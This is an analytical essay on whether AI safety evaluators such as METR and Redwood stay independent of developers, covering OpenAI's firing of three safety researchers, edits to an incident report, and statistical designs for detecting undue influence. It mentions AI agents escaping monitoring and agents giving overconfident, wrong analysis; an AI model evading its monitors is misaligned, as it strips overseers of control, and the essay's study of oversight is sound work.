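Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. All three gave their accounts on X. The table draws on *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Engadget).

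| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | Researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work and couldn't get it removed; she told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident |

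CNBC (2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. However, Korbak wrote in his own post that OpenAI gave him this reason, but that he believes the real one was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. If he is right, his contact with METR was a pretext. KJZZ reported that Balesni also called the dismissals pretextual.

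OpenAI says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken its policies more than once and had mishandled information in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its public statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI refers to a more serious breach than the researchers' letter describes, but doesn't say what it was.

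OpenAI says that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator, which implies that this work was part of it. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule than about whether contact with evaluators played a role. The researchers say that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Both sides could be partly right, because an executive could have approved the contact without approving everything the researchers passed on.

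To judge this case, outsiders would need to see the rules in force at the time, what the researchers shared, and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses that didn't involve an evaluator. None of this is public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons it can't easily disclose. He also points out that a memo in which a research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations proves little, because OpenAI would have endorsed them whatever it intended.

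Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR the following month, although METR got a narrower assessment than it had proposed. Nobody has shown that the dismissals contributed to the narrower scope.

The dismissals may also have discouraged OpenAI's remaining staff from talking to outsiders. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is his account of what they told him, and OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may decide that it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

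How the evaluators staffed their teams would have done little to protect these employees. Rotation might make the problem worse, because an engineer who is nervous about talking to outsiders would have to learn to trust a new one every few years. A dedicated team would keep its contacts for longer, but the developer could also identify those contacts more easily. Separating advisers from assessors wouldn't affect OpenAI's decisions about its own employees. A second reviewer could help if she had her own access to the company's records, since she would then depend less on what employees dared to tell her.

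Clear written rules would have helped more. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. The list of approved employees in Apollo Research's November agreement is clear, but it prevents most employees from talking to the evaluator. A better rule would specify which kinds of information need permission first and otherwise let any employee answer an evaluator's questions.

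### How METR and Redwood edited their report

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows that an evaluator can make concessions even when it is unpaid and, as far as the public knows, has not been threatened. METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. CNBC describes the team as two METR employees and a contractor. Mother Jones describes the third member as a researcher from another nonprofit, who may be the same person.

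The team's six days on site were spread over three visits. According to Reuters, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan of two days, they would have written their report from a much less complete record, even though OpenAI hadn't refused them anything. More staff would have helped too. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

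METR and Redwood let OpenAI comment on their draft. They disclosed that its feedback had led them to edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and that OpenAI had redacted non-public information. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

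This is the clearest admission by any evaluator in these episodes that a developer's possible reaction affected a report. It doesn't prove leniency, since the company's comments may have made the report more accurate. METR and Redwood could also reasonably think that a slightly gentler report was worth it if other developers then allowed similar inquiries. But changes in emphasis and tone can affect how alarmed readers are, even if every fact remains, and outsiders can't judge how large the effect was without seeing the earlier draft.

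A reader of Shlegeris's post compared an assessor to someone whose sibling confides everything in them, and who must either report a serious wrong and lose those confidences or stay silent and become complicit. Shlegeris replied that Redwood mostly avoids this dilemma because it depends little on official relationships with developers. His description is credible, though he is describing his own organisation. Yet Redwood considered the same risk when editing this report. An evaluator that could continue its work without access may still soften its wording because it wants developers to keep inviting evaluators in general.

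Neither rotation nor pooled staff would remove this motive. An evaluator who will never work with OpenAI again may still care whether the next developer calls anyone after an accident. A dedicated team would have the same concern, and perhaps a personal stake in returning to OpenAI. A functional split would help only if the people who chose the final wording cared less about future access than the investigators did. It is hard to see who those people would be in a small organisation that exists to do this work.

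A second review seems more promising here. A reviewer who hadn't dealt with OpenAI could have compared the drafts from before and after its comments, then stated publicly whether the changes made the report milder. METR and Redwood could also have written separate conclusions before discussing the wording of their joint report. Readers could then have seen whether the organisation that depends less on developers reached a harsher verdict.

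### Shared circles and careers

Some critics think these rules about payment, publication and staffing miss the main problem. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. The attacks are part of a political argument about who should oversee AI. Critics within the AI safety community make a similar complaint because they think evaluators are too gentle with developers.

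The argument is about the whole community and isn't a claim that any individual evaluator is dishonest. Evaluators and developers' safety staff have often worked together, share friends and funders, and move between each other's organisations. They tend to have similar beliefs about which risks matter and how to deal with them. An evaluating organisation also gains standing by listing the developers that work with it. Even when a contract guarantees editorial control, an evaluator may still be unwilling to write something that her friends and likely future employers would consider unreasonable.

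Defenders of the evaluators reply that this is guilt by association. People who once shared an office or a house can disagree in public. Financial regulators also hire from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and AI has the same shortage. Defenders would rather critics point to a particular decision an evaluator got wrong.

The critics answer that social ties are still evidence, even if they don't prove anything about any one person. Friends and former colleagues are more likely than strangers to share a view. People who soften a report seldom document why, so outsiders who wait for proof of a bad decision may never get it. Others in the debate accept that personal connections alone are weak evidence of misconduct, but still want at least some evaluators from outside the community.

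The critics are right that ties can matter without any misconduct, and Beim's description of the New York Fed supports them. But the evidence from other fields doesn't show that ties matter more than formal rules. In Gujarat, the same audit firms became much more truthful when someone else assigned, paid and checked them, without any change to their social circles. Bank examiners were stricter in states where more of them later took jobs in finance. In the supply-chain audits, familiar auditors reported less, but who paid made a larger difference.

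Social ties can also work against a developer's management. Evaluators' friends inside a company are often its safety researchers, who may be its best-informed critics. If OpenAI really dismissed Korbak and Balesni for the reason they say it gave, its managers objected to contacts that were keeping evaluators informed. A rule that kept evaluators away from everyone they knew at a developer could make them more independent of its safety team but much less informed.

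Rotating evaluation teams between developers would do little about shared beliefs, since each new team would come from the same community. A second reviewer from the evaluator's own staff would have the same limitation. Someone trained in another field, such as accident investigation or computer security, would be more likely to question an assumption that everyone else shared. She would need help with the technical evidence, so she might work best reviewing conclusions that specialists had drafted.

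Evaluators from outside the community may have commercial ties instead. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. METR has closer social ties to developers' safety staff but more independent funding. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. A developer that worked with both kinds of evaluator would at least be assessed by people with different reasons to be lenient.

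### Why successful pressure rarely becomes public

No named evaluator in these episodes accuses a developer of pressing for a milder finding. The people who spoke to Reuters about the negotiations were anonymous, the researchers who spoke openly had already lost their jobs at OpenAI, and METR and Redwood described their edits as their own judgement. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. The lack of named accusations could mean that developers seldom press evaluators to change findings, but it could also mean that evaluators usually give in to pressure and don't report it.

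A dispute becomes public only if an evaluator resists, the two sides fail to settle the matter privately, and someone decides that speaking out is worth the consequences. An evaluator who gives in to pressure has no dispute to report, may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and could not complain without admitting that she had softened her own finding.

Suppose developers ask evaluators for an unjustified change 100 times. If evaluators refuse 40 times and an eighth of the refusals become public, outsiders hear of five disputes. If evaluators become more dependent on developers and refuse only eight times, and the same share becomes public, outsiders hear of one. The industry then looks more harmonious, even though evaluators give in 92 times instead of 60.

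Reported disputes don't show all the pressure on evaluators, because some of it is never put into a request. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. An evaluator can leave out a sentence to avoid an argument, or an employee can fail to mention a failed test, without causing a dispute that could be reported.

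Publicity can also make pressure look more common than it is. A dismissed employee may mistake a justified decision for retaliation, and a negotiator may call an ordinary opening demand an attempt at censorship. Journalists were paying unusual attention to evaluators in October 2026, so the cluster of stories that month doesn't show that pressure had suddenly increased. These errors don't cancel out predictably, so the number of public disputes is a poor guide to how much influence developers have.

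The number of reported disputes is a poor guide to whether a staffing arrangement works. An evaluating body that guaranteed its staff other work and gave each report a second reader might have more disputes with developers than a body without these protections, because its staff could refuse developers' demands with less risk of losing work.

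## How to test whether a staffing design prevents undue influence

Suppose a team dedicated to one developer finds fault with four of its 20 safety claims, while pooled staff find fault with nine of a rival's 20. The developer may have influenced the team, the team may know reassuring facts about the developer's safeguards, or the developer may be safer than its rival. All three explanations fit these numbers, so an evaluating body can't test a staffing design just by counting the problems that different teams report at different companies.

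If both teams judge the same developer, neither has the safer company. Giving them the same documents removes some of the difference in knowledge, though not what the dedicated team has learned from months inside the company. A body can estimate how much the documents matter by having separate groups of pooled staff judge the claims with and without the confidential files. The figures here are invented:

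| Who judges the claims | Evidence | Claims faulted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled staff | Public report only | 9 |
| Other pooled staff | Public report and confidential files | 6 |
| Dedicated team | Public report and confidential files | 4 |

Access to the confidential files would explain three of the five claims that separate the top row from the bottom one. The other two could reflect influence, or things the dedicated team knows that aren't in the files. The body can ask the team to write down the facts behind each milder verdict, then have someone check them against the company's records. If the facts are accurate and the pooled staff change their minds after seeing them, knowledge explains the gap. If the team can only answer that it trusts the engineers, the gap remains unexplained, because the engineers may have earned that trust or the developer may have cultivated it.

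Knowing more about a developer doesn't always make an evaluator more lenient. METR read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and thought the public version "overall understates" how much AI development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

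Evaluators also have no set of known correct answers to check their findings against. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Most of the available tests therefore compare evaluators with each other. These tests can show that one staffing arrangement produces milder findings than another, but not which findings are right.

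### Back-checking the same 20 claims

A back-check measures how far a second team's verdict differs from the first team's on the same case. The evaluating body keeps the evidence unchanged, and the second team files its verdict before learning the first team's. Engineering colleges in Gujarat did something similar with pollution readings.

METR already grades claims one by one. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers five notable claims from Anthropic's February report. For each, METR graded the analysis, the adequacy of the information where that applied, and its own agreement with the claim. It agreed with four claims and was uncertain about one, but found significant problems with the analysis behind three. Four reviews of that size would supply 20 claims.

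Suppose a dedicated team and a pooled team judge the same 20 claims and agree on 12. The dedicated team is more lenient on seven of the other eight. If neither team tended to be more lenient, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and eight tosses have 256 equally likely outcomes. The dedicated team is more lenient on exactly seven claims in eight of these outcomes, and on all eight claims in one. The probability that it would be more lenient on at least seven is therefore 9/256, or about 0.035.

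This calculation is a one-sided sign test, which can detect only leniency in the dedicated team. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the probability to about 0.07. At the usual 5% threshold, the result is therefore significant only in the one-sided test, so the body should choose its test before it sees any verdicts. The two-sided test is better here because pooled staff could turn out to be more lenient.

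Coarse grades waste information because two teams with different views will often give the same grade, and the calculation leaves out ties such as the 12 agreements here. METR graded problems as minor, significant or critical, and never used the harshest grade in the February review. Asking each evaluator for the probability that a claim is true would produce fewer ties, though a gap between 70% and 72% may not reflect a real disagreement.

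The sign test also assumes that the disagreements are independent, but claims in one report often rest on the same evidence. Anthropic based its February conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, so a team that trusted the survey too much might judge several claims too leniently. Seven lenient verdicts could then reflect only two or three separate judgements.

Even a clear result would apply only to these two teams. The dedicated team might be lenient because of its leader's temperament rather than how the body assigns its staff. Repeating the comparison with other pairs of teams would help. If the dedicated team was milder overall in all six of six pairs, the two-sided probability of such a result by chance would be about 0.03, but few evaluators have enough people for six pairs.

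A small back-check can easily miss a real difference. If the dedicated team would be milder in three quarters of all disagreements, a back-check with eight disagreements would detect the difference only 37% of the time with a one-sided test and 10% of the time with a two-sided test. An 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test would require about 30 disagreements, or 75 claims if the teams disagreed as often as in the example.

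Back-checks fail if the second team informally hears the first team's result, or if both teams share blind spots. A team that knows it is checking colleagues may also look for faults to justify its work. The body can reduce this problem by having both teams work at the same time and telling them that either verdict may be published.

### Planting faults in the evidence

Someone outside both the developer's and the evaluators' teams can plant faults in a package of evidence, for example by changing a total or removing a failed run, and then count how many the evaluators report. The same count isn't possible with real safety claims, because nobody has a full list of their faults. A realistic planted fault could be modelled on a case from METR's February review. Anthropic had written that no participant in its survey believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned that one participant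 had never directly answered the question.

A team could miss a fault through carelessness or influence, so the package should contain both errors that make the developer look worse than it is and errors that make it look better. Suppose there are ten of each, all equally difficult to find. A careless team should miss about as many of one kind as the other. A team that catches eight of the errors that make the developer look worse but only four of those that make it look better may have started from the belief that the company is safe and questioned only what contradicted it.

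The evaluators' notes can help explain why a planted error is missing from the report. If the notes don't mention the error, the evaluators probably didn't see it. If the notes do mention it, somebody decided to leave it out of the report, and the body can ask who and why. The evaluators may have thought the error too small to mention, so the person who plants the errors should write down in advance which ones a report ought to include.

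Evaluators can defeat the method by recognising a planted fault, and they will search harder if they know when to expect one. Spreading a few altered packages over a year of ordinary work would make the faults harder to spot. The staff should agree to the practice beforehand, and whoever planted the faults must reveal them before anyone relies on the report. Planting faults in a live assessment would be reckless, because a false result could affect a decision about a real model. It would also require help from the developer's employees, who might warn the evaluators they liked.

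### Random assignment and scheduled rotation

If managers choose who joins a dedicated team, they may pick people who get on well with the developer. The team could then be lenient because of who was picked, even if working on a single company had no effect on them. To prevent this, the body lists staff who could do either job and randomly assigns each person to work on one developer or several.

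A developer can undermine random assignment if it can veto individual evaluators. If it rejects the strictest people assigned to its team and the body replaces them, the dedicated team will look lenient because of who remains. The body should therefore keep rejected evaluators in the study under their original assignment and have them judge packages that don't need the developer's permission. Their verdicts would also show whether the developer tends to reject strict evaluators.

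Random assignment balances large groups better than small ones. If four of a body's 12 evaluators are unusually strict and the body splits the 12 at random into two groups of six, three or all four of the strict ones will end up in the same group about 55% of the time. It would help to test everyone's strictness on a practice package, pair evaluators who are similarly strict, and split each pair between the groups. Colleagues would still talk to each other, so a dedicated evaluator's views could spread to the pooled staff.

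A body that already rotates its staff can compare reports from before and after each rotation. The rotation dates must be fixed in advance, because moving people after a quarrel or a weak report would make the comparison misleading. The developer's models will also have changed between reports. Having the departing and arriving evaluators judge the same frozen package at the handover removes this problem. If the body has teams at two developers, rotating them six months apart would help distinguish the effect of a handover from industry-wide changes.

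Newcomers may report more problems simply because they are seeing the file for the first time. To allow for this, the body can ask a member of the dedicated team to take over a colleague's file while an outsider also examines it. Both will be new to the file, but the team member will already know the developer. If they find the same additional problems, familiarity with the developer probably doesn't explain why the colleague left them out. If only the outsider finds them, familiarity is a likelier explanation, although the team member may have good reasons for dismissing some of them.

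Evaluators may also change their behaviour before they leave, as audit partners in China did, so the body should include reports from the middle of each evaluator's term.

### Scores just on the passing side

When a score has consequences, a suspicious number of results may fall just inside the limit, as the particle readings in Gujarat did. The test compares the number of scores in two narrow bands of equal width, one on each side of the limit. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model succeeds at more than 20% of dangerous tasks. Over several years, evaluators report 12 scores between 15% and 20% but only three between 20% and 25%. If a score near the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, 12 or more of the 15 would fall below it less than 2% of the time.

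AI companies report numbers close to thresholds. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so this isn't proof of anything improper. A single estimate near a threshold can't reveal a pattern, and the developer reported this one, not an evaluator.

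Scores can also cluster without undue influence, because a developer that knows the limit may improve its safeguards until the model just passes. Repeating the tests would help, because a real improvement is more likely to appear again than a manipulated score. Evaluators could manipulate a score without fabricating data, for instance by trying several prompts and stopping once the result is acceptable, so the body should record every run, including those it later discards.

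The method needs many scores on a common scale, but many AI safety thresholds are stated in words, not numbers. An evaluator who knows about the method can also defeat it by reporting a comfortable pass instead of a narrow one.

### Drafts, refusals and redactions

Comparing drafts with the published report shows what changed after the developer saw an evaluator's findings. Some changes can be improvements, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. It is hard to tell whether a change corrected an error or was a concession to the developer.

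METR (2026) made part of this comparison possible by publishing an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February report, with an appendix on the differences. It advised readers to use the original. The updated version leaves out one significant issue, the missing survey answer, and one minor one, because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report on both points. That was a good reason to drop them, but anyone who only counted objections would have recorded the updated review as milder.

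Anthropic had seen METR's criticisms before METR completed either version. METR sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then shared the two versions on 27 April. Comparing those versions can't show whether METR softened anything in response to the earlier exchanges. To detect that, the evaluating body would need to seal a copy of its findings before the developer saw any of them.

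Someone who took no part in the assessment should classify the changes. She could read both versions of each altered passage in random order, without knowing which came first, and judge which would worry a reader more. If the later version is usually less worrying, she can check whether the developer supplied evidence that justified the change. This works best when developers send their comments in writing.

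Evaluators can also report what they changed in response to the developer's feedback. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and that its feedback left their conclusions unchanged. This statement is useful, but outsiders would need the drafts to check it. Even complete drafts won't include criticisms that an evaluator never wrote down because she expected an argument.

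A log of refused access and redactions shows how far the developer limited the assessment. Each entry should give the date, what the evaluator asked for or wanted to publish, the developer's answer and reason, and the effect on the conclusions. METR has published much of what such a log would contain. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) went through five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR thought one of the four was only commercially sensitive. It judged that publishing any of the five would harm Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk.

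METR has also disclosed redactions from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato of METR listed three kinds of missing material, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

A count of redactions is of little use without a note on their importance, because removing one piece of key evidence can matter more than deleting a dozen names. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table of what the evaluators could and couldn't discuss. According to KSL, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details could help others speed up their own development.

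Evaluators who expect a refusal may never ask, so a log of their requests can make the developer look more generous than it is. Each assessment should therefore begin with the same written list of requests, whichever team carries it out. If the developer then grants more of the list to a dedicated team than to pooled staff, it probably trusts the dedicated team more. The log alone can't show whether the team earned that trust by keeping the developer's secrets or by being lenient.

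### Asking staff about pressure

Anonymous surveys can reveal pressure that doesn't show up in drafts or logs. The questions should be about specific events. "Did anyone ask you to change a conclusion in your last assessment without giving new evidence?" is better than "Do you feel independent?", because people understand independence differently.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic's employee survey also apply to surveys of evaluators. Anthropic told employees at the start of the questionnaire that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling out a capability level. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50%", which covers everything from nearly impossible to quite likely. Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers had implied more risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations strongly pressured anyone, but warned that such follow-ups could bias the answers.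 An evaluating body would repeat the mistake if its director spoke only to staff who had reported pressure.

It is hard to promise anonymity to a team of six, since a complaint about one meeting may identify its author. An outside organisation could survey staff at several evaluators and publish only the combined results. It could also ask whether they have experienced pressure and have each person toss a coin in private, answering "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" reports pressure or only a coin landing heads. If 60% of people answer "yes", about 20% have probably experienced pressure, because heads would account for about 50% and the other 10% would come from the half who answered truthfully.

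This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 60 respondents, the margin of error around the 20% would be about 25 percentage points either way, so the survey couldn't rule out that nobody had experienced pressure. Like the survey of Boeing's employees, it would also miss any influence that people didn't notice.

### Why counting adverse findings would take decades

The simplest trial would assign some assessments to dedicated teams and others to pooled staff, then compare how often each group reported a serious problem. Suppose pooled staff report one in 30% of assessments and dedicated teams in 15%. That is a large difference, but the trial would need about 120 assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at a two-sided 5% significance level. With much smaller groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

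No AI evaluator comes close to 240 assessments. METR's *Featured Research* lists six partnership reports between late October 2025 and late August 2026. At that rate, 240 would take more than 30 years, and the models, the companies and perhaps the contracts would change in that time. Combining assessments from several evaluators would be faster but would add differences in their methods and skills.

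A trial in which two teams judge the same claims needs far fewer assessments, because differences between cases no longer hide the difference between teams. It also produces many verdicts from each evidence package. But it only measures how evaluators judge evidence that someone has already collected, so it misses influence on what they look for.

### A trial with teams at two developers

An evaluator with one dedicated team at each of two developers could run a useful trial with fewer than 240 assessments. METR is an obvious candidate because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The trial would use eight fixed packages of evidence, four about each developer, and each package would contain ten safety claims.

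An outside researcher would assemble the packages. For its review of an Anthropic pilot report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers and spoken answers from key employees. The researcher can copy the documents and written answers exactly, but would have to transcribe the spoken answers, losing the hesitations that might have made an evaluator suspicious.

Both teams would judge all 80 claims. Each evaluator would file her own verdicts before discussing them, since a confident team leader can otherwise turn six opinions into one. If the teams disagreed on 40% of the claims, the trial would produce 32 disagreements, enough for a reasonable chance of detecting a strong tendency to favour one's own developer. These invented results show how the comparison works:

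| | Claims faulted at A, out of 40 | Claims faulted at B, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Team based at A | 8 | 16 |
| Team based at B | 16 | 12 |

The team at A faults eight fewer of A's claims than the team at B does. The team at B faults four fewer of B's claims than the team at A does. On average, each team is milder towards its own developer by six claims. The team at A is slightly milder in general, which widens the gap for A's claims and narrows it for B's, but averaging the two gaps cancels this effect. A difference in safety between the companies doesn't affect the result, because both teams judge the same claims.

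A gap of six would still reflect both influence and knowledge from outside the package. For each milder verdict, the teams should list any fact they used that wasn't in the package, and the outside researcher should check it. Planting a few errors that favour or harm each company would provide more evidence. Pooled staff who work with both developers should also judge the packages. Otherwise, the trial would show that dedicated teams favour their own companies, but not whether pooling does any better. A few people from an organisation that works with neither developer could provide a further comparison.

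The evaluator should write down the main outcome before anyone opens a package. The simplest outcome is the share of disagreements in which the team based at the company gives the milder verdict, assessed with a two-sided test. The evaluator should also state how it will treat ties and missing verdicts, and how it will allow for related claims. An outsider should hold this plan and the individual verdicts, and the evaluator should commit to publishing the result whatever it is. Otherwise, the evaluator could try several measures and report the most flattering.

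A team at company A can't read company B's confidential files without breaching the protections that allowed the evaluator in. The packages that both teams read should therefore contain public documents, or older ones that the company has cleared. A smaller part of the trial could use confidential evidence on each company's premises, where one or two approved reviewers would repeat the dedicated team's work and only the grades would leave the building. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar protection, in which some members of the audit team see certain information on site under a restrictive confidentiality agreement.

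The packages would take a lot of time. METR's review of five claims took about seven weeks from receiving the confidential material to sending Anthropic the two finished versions, although much of that time probably went on correspondence. If a fixed package took a team one week, eight would take two months. Spreading them over a year would be easier for a small organisation and would make planted errors harder to anticipate.

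### Using later incidents as a check

The trial can show that two teams disagree, and later events may help show which was right. Each team should turn some of its verdicts into predictions, such as the probability that the developer will report an agent escaping its monitoring within 12 months. A simple score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the developer does report an escape in that time, a team that gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81 and a team that gave it 40% scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, and over many predictions this scoring method rewards people for stating what they really believe.

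METR has used later experience in this way. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate, but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. One reason was that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The company's conclusion could therefore be right even though its argument was weak, so the trial should score the two separately.

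Serious incidents are rare, and a year without one doesn't prove that a lenient team was right. A warning may also lead the developer to fix the problem, which makes the evaluator who gave the warning look wrong. The researcher should record such repairs and set aside the predictions they affect. Smaller events, such as a safeguard failing a later test or a developer correcting its own report, would provide more data.

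Someone also has to discover the incidents and investigate them fairly. Investigators from the team that cleared the model would be checking their own verdict, so the trial should leave this work to people who haven't seen the earlier predictions. In July 2026, METR set out the questions that outside investigations of misbehaving AI agents should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

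### What current agreements would allow

An evaluator could begin with the public material, since neither developer would have to approve it:

| Data for the trial | What published terms and practice suggest |
|---|---|
| Public risk reports and technical reports on models | Available to anyone |
| Published versions of a review | Available for some METR reviews, with notes on the differences |
| Records of redactions | METR can disclose whether redactions affected its findings, and has published a table of affected evidence |
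| Refused requests for access | Transluce plans to publish these for its OpenAI pilot |
| Sealed drafts and developers' comments | An outside reader would probably need the developer's consent |
| Confidential evidence for a second reader | Would need approval, and at Anthropic a way through the information wall |

A trial that used only public evidence would leave out some of the material on which influence could matter most. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's admission that readers of its November report have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Two teams might agree about everything in a public report and still disagree about the redacted material. Such a trial would be a sensible start, but a reassuring result wouldn't extend to confidential work.

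Developers could make the rest of the trial possible by agreeing in advance to let an outside statistician receive grades without the evidence behind them. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ, which would cover much of what the trial needs. A developer might reasonably worry that a list of grades would reveal what it is building, so the statistician could remove the wording of the claims and report only totals.

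### Pressure that the trial would miss

The trial compares people who work for the same organisation, so it would miss pressure on that organisation's leaders. Suppose an uninfluenced evaluator would fault 20 of the 80 claims. The director fears losing both developers and encourages everyone to give them the benefit of the doubt, so each team faults only 10, and the trial shows no difference between the staffing designs. The organisation might then announce that its evaluators are independent, although all of them are equally lenient.

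Readers from an organisation that works with neither developer might expose this if they faulted many more claims. But they would know less about both companies, so the director could blame the gap on their inexperience. The sealed verdicts would be stronger evidence. If individual evaluators privately faulted 20 claims and the organisation published only ten of those criticisms, someone above them probably removed the rest. An outsider would still need to read the reasons, because good editors also remove unsound criticisms.

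Leaders can also influence an assessment before there is a verdict to seal, by choosing which developers to approach, which questions to ask and which staff to hire. If a director quietly drops a difficult investigation, there is no package for the two teams to disagree about. Anonymous surveys might reveal this if staff know what was dropped. The outside researcher could also ask for a list of the investigations that the organisation considered and rejected, with the reasons.

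Evaluators who know that someone is comparing their verdicts may be stricter than usual during the trial, and a developer that knows about the trial may avoid applying pressure until it ends. A trial lasting a year also can't show how ten years at one company changes an evaluator. Repeating a few packages every year would help, provided the organisation doesn't choose the packages or score the results itself.

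Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American regulator of audit firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could hold the sealed verdicts, demand the drafts and examine how leaders chose what to investigate. It would need its own funding and a legal right to see the evidence, or developers could pressure it in the same way.
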